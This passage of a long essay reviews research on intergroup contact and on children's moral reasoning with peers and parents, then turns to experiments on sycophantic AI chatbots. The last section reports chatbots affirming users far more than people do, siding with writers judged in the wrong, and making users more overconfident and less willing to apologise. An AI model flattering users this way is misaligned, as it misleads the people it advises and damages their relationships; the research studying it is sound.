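Lowe had earlier run cricket leagues in India, randomly assigning men to teams of their own caste or of mixed castes. He also randomized which teams played each other, so some men met other castes mainly as teammates and others mainly as opponents. Men whose teammates all came from other castes later picked about 50% more other-caste players for a future match. Meeting other castes as opponents had no such benefit and may have done slight harm, though that estimate is imprecise. Lowe also paid some teams for individual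 performance and others for team performance. This made little difference, so the benefit of sharing a goal seems to survive some rivalry between teammates.

An opponent is just as independent as a teammate, so independence alone can't explain why one kind of contact helped and the other didn't.

Working together can improve attitudes even when it doesn't go smoothly. Lowe describes an experiment by Arkadev Ghosh in a factory in West Bengal, where Hindus worked in all-Hindu or mixed Hindu-Muslim teams. Mixing lowered output on jobs that needed constant coordination, but those were also the only jobs on which it tended to improve Hindus' attitudes toward Muslims. This somewhat supports Perry's defense of social friction, but workers on those jobs also had to deal with each other more, and the extra contact may have been what improved attitudes.

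Roommates have less choice about dealing with each other. In *Interaction, Stereotypes, and Performance* (2022), Corno, La Ferrara and Burns studied a large South African university that assigned roommates at random. They used implicit association tests, which measure how quickly people link a group with good or bad qualities. White students who lived with someone of another race came to hold weaker negative stereotypes of Black students, and friendships between races became more common. Black students in mixed rooms got better grades, passed more exams and dropped out less. According to the research network J-PAL, a Black student's grades were 0.12 standard deviations higher with an unprejudiced White roommate than with one of average prejudice.

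The new friendships are better evidence than the quicker test responses that these students had come to care about different people. A quicker response may not be a change of value, because someone's automatic associations could weaken without their noticing, and they could hardly steer or endorse a change they didn't know about.

Some of the changes also wore off. Lowe describes an experiment in which Norwegian army recruits shared rooms during an eight-week boot camp. Men who had lived with women held more egalitarian views afterwards, but six months later no difference remained. If a change in values has to last to count, these men's values did not change. More than half the outcomes in Clochard's review were measured during the contact or straight after it, which is too early to tell whether any change lasted.

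### From one teammate to a whole group

The Iraqi result is typical. Lowe compared outcomes within the same experiments and found that contact improved feelings and behavior toward a whole group by 0.14 to 0.2 standard deviations less than it improved outcomes that included the people participants had met. Few experiments allow this comparison, and Clochard found only a slight difference. Pettigrew and Tropp had reported that the benefits typically extended to the entire group, but the stricter evidence gives less reason to expect that.

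Failing to generalize can be reasonable. One likable Muslim striker is weak evidence about the Muslims of Iraq, and a teammate who changed his view of millions of people because of him would be reasoning badly, even if his new view was kinder. He would also be wrong to treat every decent Muslim he met as an exception. Lowe points out that we can't tell from existing experiments whether the small effects come from reasonable caution or from this second mistake, because nobody has worked out how much a perfectly rational person would generalize.

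Whether contact changes people's beliefs about a group seems to depend on how many of its members they meet. Chakraborty, Lowe and colleagues assigned Hindus to work either with the same Muslim for six days or with a different Muslim each day. Working with one person did more to create social and economic ties, but only those who met several people changed their beliefs about Muslims in general. Neither arrangement changed how they behaved toward Muslims in general. If this holds more widely, Maya's old friend can give her someone to be loyal to, but it would probably take several strangers like the one on the train to change what she thinks families owe each other.

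Values have to hold across situations, and by that standard most of the Iraqi players made some friends but hardly gained a new value. Caring about a particular person is still a change in what someone cares about, and for many people it may be how a broader change begins, but two months of soccer seldom led to one.

### Contact through a screen or through other people

Seven of Lowe's experiments took place online, and their effects were about 0.25 SD larger than those of in-person contact. In six of the seven, people exchanged only text messages. Most of these experiments paired supporters of rival political parties. In one, Rossiter and Carlson had Americans either chat about the 2020 election with someone from the other party or write an essay about it alone. Three days later, those who had chatted were 0.36 SD less hostile to the other party than those who had written essays.

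This is a rare direct comparison between talking to an independent person and thinking alone, and the conversation did better. But an essay is a poor substitute for the reflection Railton or Yudkowsky had in mind, since participants writing one learned nothing new about the other side. Lowe suggests that people may feel less anxious online, or that online experiments hold their attention better. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered to match, in which case some of the advantage isn't real.

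People can also come to think better of another group without taking part in any contact themselves, because a member of their own group has a close friend in it. Psychologists call this extended contact. Evaluations of real-world programs against ethnic prejudice have found benefits from both face-to-face and indirect contact, including virtual contact.

An experiment in Nigeria suggests that bringing groups together might change attitudes across a whole community. Grady and colleagues, whose work Lowe summarizes, randomly chose ten communities with conflicts between farmers and herders for an 18-month program. Farmers and herders sat together on committees that spent money on projects such as boreholes. The program also held public forums and helped local leaders with mediation. Compared with people in five communities that had no program, people in these ten reported better attitudes toward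 the other group and felt safer, although most hadn't taken part directly. But the effect doesn't always spread. When Lebanese and Syrian teenagers attended classes together, their parents' attitudes mostly stayed the same.

Members of a group may not be the best people to change others' attitudes toward that group. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla sent canvassers to homes in Florida. Some talked with residents about transgender people and asked them to consider a transgender person's perspective, while others talked about recycling. The conversations about transgender people raised tolerance by 0.3 to 0.4 SD, and three later experiments found effects about half as large. By Lowe's calculation, having a transgender canvasser in Florida added about 0.1 SD at the first follow-up and nothing detectable after that. In the later experiments, immigrant canvassers made attitudes slightly worse.

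In an experiment in Chennai, India, Webb asked people to choose a worker for a grocery delivery. They were 32% less likely to choose a transgender woman than a worker who wasn't transgender, but this discrimination disappeared among people who had first discussed hiring with two neighbors they knew. Most of what the neighbors said was favorable to transgender workers.

These results count against the idea that people must meet a group to become less prejudiced against it. They don't show that people don't need independent agents, because the canvassers and neighbors were independent too. Webb's participants heard their neighbors' real opinions, which could have been hostile. The results best fit the claim about societies, since someone has to bring an unfamiliar view into a community, but friends and neighbors can then pass it on.

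### When exposure makes things worse

People can also encounter opposing views without having a relationship with anyone who holds them. For *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018), Bail, Argyle and colleagues offered Democrats and Republicans money to follow a Twitter bot that retweeted politicians and opinion leaders from the other side. The Republicans became substantially more conservative. The Democrats became slightly more liberal, but the change was small enough that it could have been due to chance. If people simply ignored views too far from their own, as bounded confidence models assume, the Republicans' views would not have changed.

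The politicians were sincere and independent of the people following the bot, but those people shared no goal with them and couldn't expect an answer if they objected. The exposure was also partly tailored, because the researchers chose each person's bot to oppose that person's party. So the experiment gives reason for caution both about choosing opponents for people and about exposing them to independent voices they never have to deal with in person.

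Being near people from other groups can also increase prejudice if nobody talks, as Mousa notes several experiments have found. In one, Ryan Enos had Spanish speakers wait at commuter train stations, and non-Hispanic passengers who saw them became less tolerant. Maya's encounter was different because the stranger spoke to her.

Even carefully arranged contact sometimes has the wrong effect. The Lebanese and Syrian teenagers spent 12 weeks in a support program, some of them in mixed classes. Those in mixed classes were less prejudiced two weeks later, but also five percentage points less likely to attend an event about the other group's culture. At a youth camp in India, Hindus whose teams were half Muslim were less willing to play with a Muslim they didn't know than those whose teams were one-fifth Muslim. Lowe estimates that about a quarter of programs meeting all of Allport's conditions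 would have a negative effect.

One explanation for the Lebanese result is that the teenagers had had enough contact for a while. Someone who spends 12 weeks in a mixed class and then skips a cultural evening hasn't necessarily become less tolerant. It would be more worrying if the teenagers also avoided their former classmates.

Allport's conditions are a poor guide to which programs will work. In Lowe's review, in-person experiments that met all four did no better than the rest. Clochard had outside raters judge how far each study met the conditions, and found that studies rated higher on common goals tended to have smaller effects, though this may only reflect other differences between the studies. Experiments that vary one condition at a time, like the cricket leagues, give the conditions more support. In Mexico, supporters of rival parties worked together on a ten-minute task, and the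 benefits lasted only when both partners' answers counted equally. The conditions probably help, but meeting them doesn't guarantee a large effect.

### Contact and support for social change

Most contact research tests whether members of an advantaged group become less prejudiced. Contact may also change the disadvantaged people they meet. Critics have argued that friendly contact could distract disadvantaged people from injustice and make them less willing to fight it.

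Reimer and Sengupta (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of the “Ironic” Effects of Intergroup Contact*, tested this with 98 studies of 213,085 members of disadvantaged groups. People who had more contact with other groups perceived slightly less injustice (a correlation of −0.07), took part in slightly less collective action such as protests (−0.06), and were slightly less supportive of policies meant to help their group (−0.07). The result for collective action is the least certain. A correlation of −0.07 accounts for only about half of 1% of the variation between people. Reimer and Sengupta also estimate that 25% to 36% of studies, depending on the outcome, would find the opposite pattern.

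Nearly all the evidence comes from surveys that questioned people only once, so it can't show that contact caused the difference. Reimer and Sengupta found another explanation. People who have more good experiences with an advantaged group tend to have fewer bad ones, and bad experiences may make people notice discrimination and want to resist it. When Reimer and Sengupta accounted for bad experiences, good ones were no longer associated with the three outcomes.

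Even so, warmer feelings are not a reliable measure of healthy value change. A woman whose colleagues are kind to her may like their group more but understand her own situation less if their kindness leads her to stop believing that employers discriminate against her group. Someone who becomes angry after repeated insults may be responding to good evidence. A program that made enslaved people friendlier to their enslavers and less likely to protest would have looked like a success on most scales of prejudice.

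### What the experiments compare

Contact researchers mostly measure how people feel about a group and how they treat its members. They rarely check whether a change was healthy, so their results tell us more about what changed than about how it changed. They could easily test at least whether people endorse the change. Mousa, for example, could tell the Christian players that a random draw had given them Muslim teammates and ask whether they stood by their new friendships. Many would probably say yes, because most friendships begin by chance.

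It is harder to tell whether independence mattered. In the experiments behind Lowe's figure of 0.08 SD, the treatment and control groups both usually met real people. Christians on all-Christian teams, for example, also got three newcomers with aims and personalities of their own. The comparison therefore measures the added effect of meeting someone from a different social group instead of one's own. If meeting independent people improves values in general, both groups benefited, and the comparison can't detect it.

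Lowe found only five experiments that also compared people who met members of their own group with people who had no program. The average effect on relations with the other group was 0.03 SD, with a plausible range of −0.08 to 0.13. In one of the five, Christian and Muslim men in Nigeria took a 16-week vocational course, and those in single-religion classes later discriminated more than men who had taken no course. Their classmates were independent of them but evidently didn't provide the challenge they needed.

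A person from another group also brings unfamiliar facts and habits. A book, a film or an assistant fitted to its user could supply some of these. The Muslim newcomers were independent people, but Mousa designed their encounters with the Christians to go well. She kept Muslims to about a quarter of each mixed squad, partly so that the Christians would feel comfortable, and chose only Muslims who, like the Christians, had been displaced by the Islamic State.

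A different experiment would be needed to separate the effect of a partner's independence from the effect of hearing an unfamiliar view. All participants would hear the same unfamiliar view in conversation, some from a person who holds it and speaks freely, and others from a partner who had studied them and adjusted every reply to suit them. Months later, the researchers would tell both groups how the conversations had been set up and ask whether they still endorsed the views they had formed.

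## Do children need equals who do not defer to them?

Woolman objected to slavery without anyone persuading him to, but he had grown up among people who expected him to answer for what he did. If people learn to hold themselves to account because others first held them to account, independent people should matter most in childhood. Psychologists have compared how children reason about right and wrong with adults, who have power over them, and with other children, who mostly don't.

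### Constraint and cooperation

In *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget drew on watching children play marbles to distinguish two ways they come to follow rules. Under what he called constraint, children accept rules from adults out of respect for authority, while under cooperation they work rules out among equals. According to Macmillan's *Moral Judgment*, a textbook account, Piaget believed that games teach children that people make the rules and can change them by agreement.

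Suppose a dog knocks a marble out of the ring and two eight-year-olds disagree about whether it counts. If a father settles it, the game continues and neither child has to think about it further. If no adult is there, each child has to find a reason the other will accept, or stop playing. Piaget thought that children who disagree with an adult usually give in, and so have no motive to reason. But an equal's view is as good as their own, so they have to reconcile the two.

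Adults can pass on moral views with little argument. In *The Impact of Testimony on Children's Moralization of Novel Actions*, Rottman, Young and Kelemen (2017) told seven-year-olds about unfamiliar actions that seemed to harm nobody. Children who heard an adult express disgust or anger about an action became more likely to call it wrong.

Piaget had less evidence that equals do better. His view was still so influential that researchers on moral reasoning largely neglected families for decades, as Berkowitz (1991) complains in *Talking Good*.

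### Discussing a dilemma with a friend or a mother

To test Piaget's idea, researchers needed a way to tell whether two people were reasoning together or just taking turns to talk. Marvin Berkowitz and John Gibbs proposed the concept of transactive discussion, in which people engage with and rework each other's reasoning. "Your idea might get the little girl in trouble" is transactive because the speaker finds a fault in the other person's proposal. Asking for a reason or clarifying one's own idea in reply also counts, but simply repeating a proposal does not.

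In *Transactive Discussions With Peers and Adults*, Kruger and Tomasello (1986) paired 48 girls aged 7 and 11 with either another girl of the same age or their mother to discuss moral dilemmas. With peers, the girls reasoned transactively in a larger share of their turns, did so more spontaneously, and criticized their partner's logic more often. Mothers asked a lot of questions, so with them the girls mostly explained themselves in response.

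The difference in how the girls talked may not have affected what they learned. *The Effect of Peer and Adult-Child Transactive Discussions on Moral Reasoning* (Kruger, 1992) therefore measured girls' reasoning before and after a discussion. Kruger recruited another 48 girls, with an average age of 8.6, from Girl Scout troops in Atlanta. Each girl had a friend and a mother willing to take part, and Kruger randomly assigned her to talk with one of them. The pair discussed two dilemmas about fair sharing until they agreed, with no experimenter in the room. Kruger scored each girl's reasons on a scale with ten points between levels of reasoning, regardless of which solution the girl favored.

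Girls who talked to a friend scored 35.3 on average afterwards, and girls who talked to their mother scored 32.5. The gap is about 0.6 standard deviations, or less than a third of a level. The friends' group started slightly ahead, at 32.8 against 32.0. Kruger tested only for a difference in the direction Piaget predicted, and a test for a difference in either direction would barely have been statistically significant. The final interview also came straight after the discussion, so the result may show how an hour with a friend affects a girl's next conversation more than how she develops.

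Younger children show a similar pattern. Mammen, Köymen and Tomasello (2019), in *Children’s reasoning with peers and parents about moral dilemmas*, told 72 German children aged 4 and 6 stories in which two characters promise each other something and then a third needs help. In one story, two children promise to stay on the see-saw until lunch, but then Max asks for a push on the swings. One keeps the promise and the other helps Max. Each child had to agree with a peer or their mother on how to divide five gemstones, which can't be split evenly, between the two characters. The first row of the table shows the total number of reasons divided by the number of children.

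| | Age 4, with peer | Age 4, with mother | Age 6, with peer | Age 6, with mother |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons given per child | 2.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 6.7 |
| Share given without being asked | 98% | 24% | 88% | 51% |
| Share that challenged the partner | 48% | 7% | 33% | 4% |

Children gave more reasons with their mothers than with peers, in conversations three to four times as long, but they hardly ever used those reasons to disagree. Mothers also adapted what they said to the child's age. They appealed to general rules, such as keeping promises, in 31% of their reasons with six-year-olds and 17% with four-year-olds. They also suggested solutions more often with the older children, such as giving Max a push and then going back to the see-saw. Mammen and colleagues didn't measure the children's reasoning afterwards, so we can't tell whether the arguments with peers taught them more than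 the mothers' explanations did.

### Parents who draw a child out

Kruger's data complicate the case for peers. Girls paired with their mothers tended to score higher afterwards when the two commented freely on each other's ideas (a correlation of 0.60, or 0.44 after allowing for the girls' earlier scores). These mothers had as much authority as the others, but they and their daughters argued more like friends. But perhaps some of the girls argued more and scored better because they were more confident.

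Walker, Hennig and Krettenauer (2000) followed children for four years from about age 10 and related their development to how they had discussed dilemmas with parents and peers. According to Li's summary in *The Development of Language and Morality as Forms of Social Action* (2022), transactive discussion was not strongly related to later moral reasoning. Children developed more when the other person repeated or drew out their opinions and encouraged them. Walker and colleagues recommended "a gentle Socratic style" of questioning. In Kruger's experiment, by contrast, the pattern of a mother questioning and a daughter explaining herself was almost unrelated to the daughter's later score (a correlation of 0.02). Kruger suggests that this kind of questioning may take more than one session to work, which would reconcile the two findings.

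Berkowitz describes a study by Walker and Taylor of families with children aged 7 to 16. How parents discussed a real problem the child had brought up best predicted the child's development over the next two years. Children developed most when their parents asked questions, gave support and offered reasoning somewhat more advanced than the child's. These are correlations, and parents who talk like this probably differ in other ways too. But Berkowitz also cites a few studies in which researchers trained parents to discuss moral issues more openly, and the children's reasoning then developed faster.

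Children may need different styles of argument from peers and parents. Berkowitz reports that children and adolescents gained most from arguments with peers when each tried to win, but that the same approach didn't help in families. A parent who tries to beat a nine-year-old in an argument has an unfair advantage, and the child knows it. So children don't seem to need equals for every advance in moral reasoning, but they do seem to need adults who leave them room to answer.

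### Arguments one stage above the child

The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg extended Piaget's work into a sequence of six stages. A child at the first stage might say that stealing is wrong because you get punished, and one at the second that you should help people so that they will help you. People at the third stage appeal to empathy and good conduct, those at the fourth to what society needs, and those at the last two to rights and universal principles. Kohlberg's followers thought that people advance when they hear reasoning one stage above their own, because it conflicts with what they think but is close enough to understand. A teacher who applied this theory would tailor arguments to the child, much as the assistant softens an opposing view until Maya can consider it.

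The best-known test was a program of classroom discussions that Moshe Blatt and Kohlberg published in 1975. Berkowitz reviewed it in 1981 in *A Critical Appraisal of the Educational and Psychological Perspectives on Moral Discussion* and found that Blatt had hardly matched his arguments to the children's stages. In the published transcripts, he mostly pointed out contradictions and raised awkward considerations, and seldom made a clear argument at any particular stage. Middle-class children also gained almost as much from discussions with no leader. Elliot Turiel's 1966 experiment, the one usually cited for the one-stage rule, found little or no development. The children who heard arguments one stage above their own mainly stayed where they were, while the comparison group slipped back.

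Mixing students at different stages of moral reasoning seems to have mattered more than what the teacher said. *Secondary School Moral Discussion Programmes Led by Social Studies Teachers* (Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues, 1977) found substantial change in some classrooms but not in others, and classes with a wider mix of stages were more likely to advance. In a more precise experiment by Berkowitz, Gibbs and Broughton, pairs of undergraduates held five discussions over about two months. Students developed more when their partner was about a third of a stage above them than when their partner was at the same stage or as much as a full stage ahead.

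That experiment supports tailoring the challenge to the person, but the researchers tailored only the choice of partner, and the undergraduates still said what they thought. If the experiment is a fair guide, someone could use an assistant to find people worth arguing with, then argue with them directly. Those people would still give their sincere views, though an app that chose all of Maya's opponents would have a great deal of influence over her.

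Kohlberg's stages have held up less well than the idea that discussion helps. None of the people he followed into adulthood had reached the sixth stage by 1976, and he wondered whether "maybe it was all my imagination in the first place". *Sociomoral Reasoning in Adults with ADHD* explains that Gibbs later dropped the principled stages because he didn't think they were consistent across cultures. In *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) replaced stages with schemas, which are general ways of understanding a moral problem. They also think theories like Kohlberg's are most useful for questions about laws and institutions, and less useful for how people treat each other face to face, where most of Maya's difficulties lie.

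Researchers have also revised the view that young children are merely obedient. Vaish and Tomasello, in *The Early Ontogeny of Human Cooperation and Morality*, point out that Piaget and Kohlberg both relied on judgments children could put into words. Gasser, Preisig and colleagues (2026), in *Improving children’s collective and individual moral reasoning through small-group discussions*, summarize later work which found that even three-year-olds think moral rules hold regardless of what an authority says. Children evidently have some moral views to argue for well before Piaget expected, but whether they get to argue for them depends partly on who they are talking to.

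### Equality, disagreement and room to reply

Unlike a mother, a friend has no authority over the child. Friends also disagree more openly, leave more room for an answer and make less effort to explain things at the child's level. Mothers adjusted to their children and also had authority over them, so we can't tell from Mammen's comparison which of these led the children to argue less. The result would count against tailored assistants if the cause was the adjusting, but would have little bearing on them if it was the authority.

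Some evidence suggests that adults' authority matters, or at least how they use it. Gasser and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 704 Swiss children, aged about 10, in 41 classrooms. In about half of the classrooms, teachers learned to hand over control of discussions and to encourage children to give reasons and challenge each other. Over a school year, small groups in these classes discussed up to four children's books about exclusion by peers. The other classes had their usual lessons. The researchers tested the children with new dilemmas, such as whether to keep a promise to show a newcomer around the playground when friends need another soccer player.

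By June, children in the program challenged another person's statement an average of 0.63 times per discussion, compared with 0.09 times in the other classes. The children also wrote down what they thought the character should do. At the start, about 60% in both groups gave no relevant reason for their answer. By the end, this fell to 35% in the program and 50% in the other classes. Few children in either group (11% and 9%) mentioned both fairness and loyalty to friends.

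The teachers stayed in the room and led every discussion, so adults don't have to leave for children to argue. But the trial compared a whole program with ordinary lessons, so some of the benefit may have come from extra attention, direct teaching about how to argue, or children learning what the researchers hoped to hear. Nobody tested the children again after the program ended.

A scripted partner makes it easier to isolate the effect of disagreement. In *Disagreement, justification, and equitable moral judgments*, Li and Tomasello (2022) had 129 children aged 4 to 5½ talk to a puppet while deciding how to share things out in simple stories. The puppet either agreed or disagreed with the child, and either asked for reasons or didn't. Children this young often insist on equal shares even when one person deserves more. They were more likely to decide fairly when the puppet disagreed or asked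 for reasons than when it simply agreed.

This is the section's best evidence that designed challenge can be enough. The puppet had no views of its own and responded according to what the child had just said, much like the assistant instructed to challenge Maya. Disagreement helped even when the puppet gave no argument. Li suggests that just learning that someone disagrees may make children reconsider, since they may take it as a sign that they have missed something. That explanation works only while the child believes the disagreement is real. Four-year-olds may well treat a puppet as having opinions, but Maya knows that her assistant was instructed to object.

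The effect may also be narrow. Li said the team had found it only for fairness, and that disagreeing with children wouldn't necessarily make them more honest or generous (Duke University research blog, republished by Medical Xpress, 2022).

None of these experiments tests independence. A mother formed her views on promises long before her child had any, so she is independent even when she chooses her words to suit a four-year-old. The friends were independent too, although each girl in Kruger's study had nominated her own partner. To test independence, researchers would have to compare independent and tailored partners who had equal status, disagreed equally often and gave the child as much room to reply.

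The experiments also leave out the feedback that playmates give each other every day. *Social Influences on Early Fairness Expectations in Toddlers* describes how children who quarrel over toys see each other's reactions and live with the results of an unfair exchange. A girl discussing how fictional children should share gets no such feedback, because they can't refuse to play with her tomorrow if she is unfair to them.

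### Friends with bad values

Piaget's argument explains why equals might make children think, but it doesn't show that they will think well. In *It's Okay, Everyone Else Is Doing It*, Decrop and McCart studied delinquent friends and moral disengagement, the habit of finding excuses that make wrongdoing seem acceptable. The two tended to rise and fall together from adolescence into early adulthood, but the study found only limited evidence about which led to the other. Teenagers may learn the excuses from delinquent friends, or those who already make excuses may seek out such friends.

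A group of equals can exert as much pressure as an adult. As children get older, they understand better how disloyalty threatens a group, and some use this to justify excluding members who don't conform. No parent is in charge of such a group, but a child who objects may lose all their friends. Cooperation in Piaget's sense requires people who can disagree and still play together afterwards. In line with this, Gasser and colleagues cite a finding that adolescents who could handle disagreements with a close friend while staying on good terms were less susceptible to bad influence from their peers.

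An assistant could help a child whose friends all share the same bad values, just as a decent parent could. The child might practice saying no, or hear for the first time that other people would find the group's behavior cruel. But the child will still have to face those friends, and an assistant that made it pleasant to avoid them altogether could leave the child with no peers to practice with.

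### From children's reasoning to adults' values

Most of these studies measured how well children explained their judgments, not what they cared about. A girl can move up Kruger's scale by giving a better reason for the division she already favored. Two studies came closer to measuring values. The children in Li and Tomasello's study changed how much they gave to each person, and the pupils in Gasser and colleagues' study mentioned fairness more often. But those choices concerned imaginary people, and neither study checked months later whether the children treated anyone differently.

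Adults also have skills that children are still learning. Maya can imagine objections, put off a decision and notice that she is being unfair. If she learned these skills by arguing with her brother at seven, she may be able to use them alone at thirty-five, and a tailored assistant would do her less harm than it would do a child. On that view, the whole-life claim is most plausible as a claim about childhood. An adult who had already developed soundly might need independent people only now and then.

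There is some evidence that argument still helps in adulthood. Kruger summarizes earlier studies, most of them with adults, in which groups told to reach agreement on moral dilemmas advanced more than groups that talked without having to agree and more than people who considered the dilemmas alone. People who actively debated also changed more than people who only listened, which is some evidence against Mill's suggestion that the bystander benefits most. These studies again measured the quality of reasoning. People thinking alone also had nobody to give them new information, which may explain part of their disadvantage.

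Nucci (2016), in *Recovering the role of reasoning in moral education*, argues that moral development continues after adolescence as people gradually apply their morality to the wider settings of adult life, and as discussion leads individuals and societies to revise their views of existing practices. Maya may have learned all she needed about sharing by age ten, but ten-year-olds don't have to decide what a brother owes for a van. If that is typical, skills learned among equals in childhood can prepare adults to judge new cases, but they can't supply the objections that come up in those cases.

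## What agreeable assistants do to judgment and relationships

An adult who needs an objection they haven't thought of can ask for advice, and many people now ask a chatbot. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from AI. Cheng, Lee and colleagues and several other teams have tested what happens when the chatbot takes the user's side, as Maya's agreeable assistant did. Their results seem to conflict, largely because the teams compared the agreeable chatbot with different things.

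### How often assistants take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 leading language models approved of what a user had done or planned to do. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people approved 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. The team also tested the models on 2,000 Reddit posts in which the writer described a conflict and readers voted that the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these posts. They also approved of the acts described in 47% of 6,560 statements about possibly harmful behavior, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

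Overall, the models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. The 49% seems to be a gap in percentage points, because the human rate on the forum posts was zero by design, and a relative increase over zero is undefined. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

A high approval rate doesn't prove sycophancy, since many users may be right. A stricter test is to describe the same conflict to the model from each side. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) did this with 1,591 conflicts and the model GPT-5.4-mini. Without special instructions, the model told both parties that they weren't at fault in 25% of the conflicts. Instructions to judge claims on their merits lowered this to 19%, and instructions to agree raised it to 63%. Sometimes nobody is at fault, so clearing both parties isn't always a mistake. But an assistant that does this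 often might well tell Maya's brother that he was right to call the loan a gift.

### Approval and disapproval in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined being the writer of a forum post. The forum's readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, but participants didn't know this. They read an AI reply that either approved of what the writer had done or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight turns with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of their behavior. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

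| Experiment | Participants | Effect of approval on feeling in the right | Effect of approval on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the tone | 804 | +2.07 points (62%) | −1.34 points (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, varying the stated source | 801 | +1.55 points (43%) | −1.04 points (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

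The effects were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people had already made up their minds about those. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of those who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

In the first experiment, some replies sounded like a warm friend and others sounded neutral and machine-like. Tone made no detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, so developers probably can't fix sycophancy by making assistants sound less warm. The result is more encouraging for challenge tailored to the person, because friendly criticism seems to have worked about as well as neutral criticism.

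In the second experiment, an AI system wrote all the replies, but the researchers told half the participants that a person had written them. Those participants trusted their adviser more and rated the advice more highly, but approval swayed both groups about equally. Approving replies seem to have had this effect because they were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, an omission that changing the tone or labelling the source does not correct. Participants often called the approving assistant "objective" or "fair", and those who considered their adviser objective were more strongly affected.

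In the label test, believing that a stranger had judged them did not change how participants judged themselves when the wording was the same. A real stranger might still help by saying something different or by answering back.

All these figures compare approval with disapproval, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from each. In the live chat, people's average rating of how right they were was roughly 4.1 after disapproval and roughly 5.1 after approval. If the average without any chat were, hypothetically, 4.8, approval would have raised it by 0.3 and disapproval would have lowered it by 0.7, so most of the difference would have come from disapproval.

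Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral reply but found that people often took it as approval. In the live chat, their disapproving chatbot was no fairer than the approving one, since each one's verdict was set before the conversation began. Participants were in much the same position as Maya with her two assistants.

### Comparisons with a neutral assistant and with none

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did compare a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, in an additional experiment with 1,099 people. Discussing a conflict once with the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or make them worse at taking that person's perspective, than discussing it with the neutral one.

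This doesn't contradict the earlier experiments. Maya could feel more certain that she was right to be angry without thinking any worse of her brother. The neutral chatbot may also not have been entirely neutral. Ibrahim and colleagues made it by having a second model remove validating language from ordinary replies, and users may still have found the replies approving. But if the chatbot was neutral, a single exposure to affirmation harms people's view of an opponent less than the comparison with a critic suggests.

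Neither experiment shows whether people would have been better off without the chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this with 1,510 Americans in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). Each participant made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how much of $3 to send to another participant or how to invest some money. They first said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes. One chatbot behaved like an ordinary assistant, and another was instructed to make people feel confident in their leaning.

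The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, but it still drew people away from that leaning. Without a chat, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up about 1.03 standard deviations apart. Talking to the ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth, while the more sycophantic one left it almost unchanged. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the gap to widen.

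The proposed explanation is that even a sycophantic adviser mentions some things the user has overlooked. The other 38% of the considerations went against the user's leaning, and the user was most likely to have neglected those. Consistent with this, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller on questions with a correct answer. But most of the benefit disappeared with the more sycophantic chatbot.

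This is the best evidence that an ordinary agreeable assistant can leave people better informed than no assistant. It applies less well to Maya's quarrel. The decisions came with a full description, so the chatbot had nearly all the information it needed to identify what the user had missed. Maya's assistant has no information about the rent, so it can't mention it, however balanced its answers are. Some of the decisions were moral, and the chatbot narrowed the gap there too, but they concerned strangers whom the participants had no reason to resent.

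### Flattery and one-sided facts

People can feel flattered without changing their minds. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people to test the effects of different parts of sycophancy. Hedrih (2026) describes the experiments in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first, people discussed gun control with a chatbot that validated their view, questioned it or had no special instructions, while a control group talked to the chatbot about cats and dogs. The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third compared chatbots that gave facts with chatbots that only validated or disagreed.

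Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones did the opposite. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, chatbots without special instructions had no effect. The shift toward extreme views came mainly from one-sided facts, and people's enjoyment came from validation. In their own data, Conlon and Schwardmann similarly found that the share of supporting arguments predicted a conversation's effect on people's choices better than flattery did.

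If this is right, an assistant could stay warm without distorting people's judgment, as long as it didn't select facts to suit them. But users may not recognize a fair selection. Rathje and colleagues found that people considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased, although both were following instructions to take a side.

One-sided feedback may also cause problems on purely factual questions. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to discover a rule, giving them feedback that either tended to confirm their guesses or could prove them wrong. Conlon and Schwardmann cite the study as evidence that AI can make people more likely to seek confirmation of what they already believe.

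### Three weeks of affirmation

A friend can correct the effects of one bad conversation, provided the person still goes to that friend. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore ran five preregistered studies, with 3,075 participants, on how affirmation affects people's other relationships.

Researchers first asked 228 people what they wanted from an adviser. People wanted understanding and reassurance much more from someone close to them than from AI, but they wanted practical information about equally from both. Another 391 people then discussed a personal problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot gave them more understanding and reassurance than the neutral one, but no more information.

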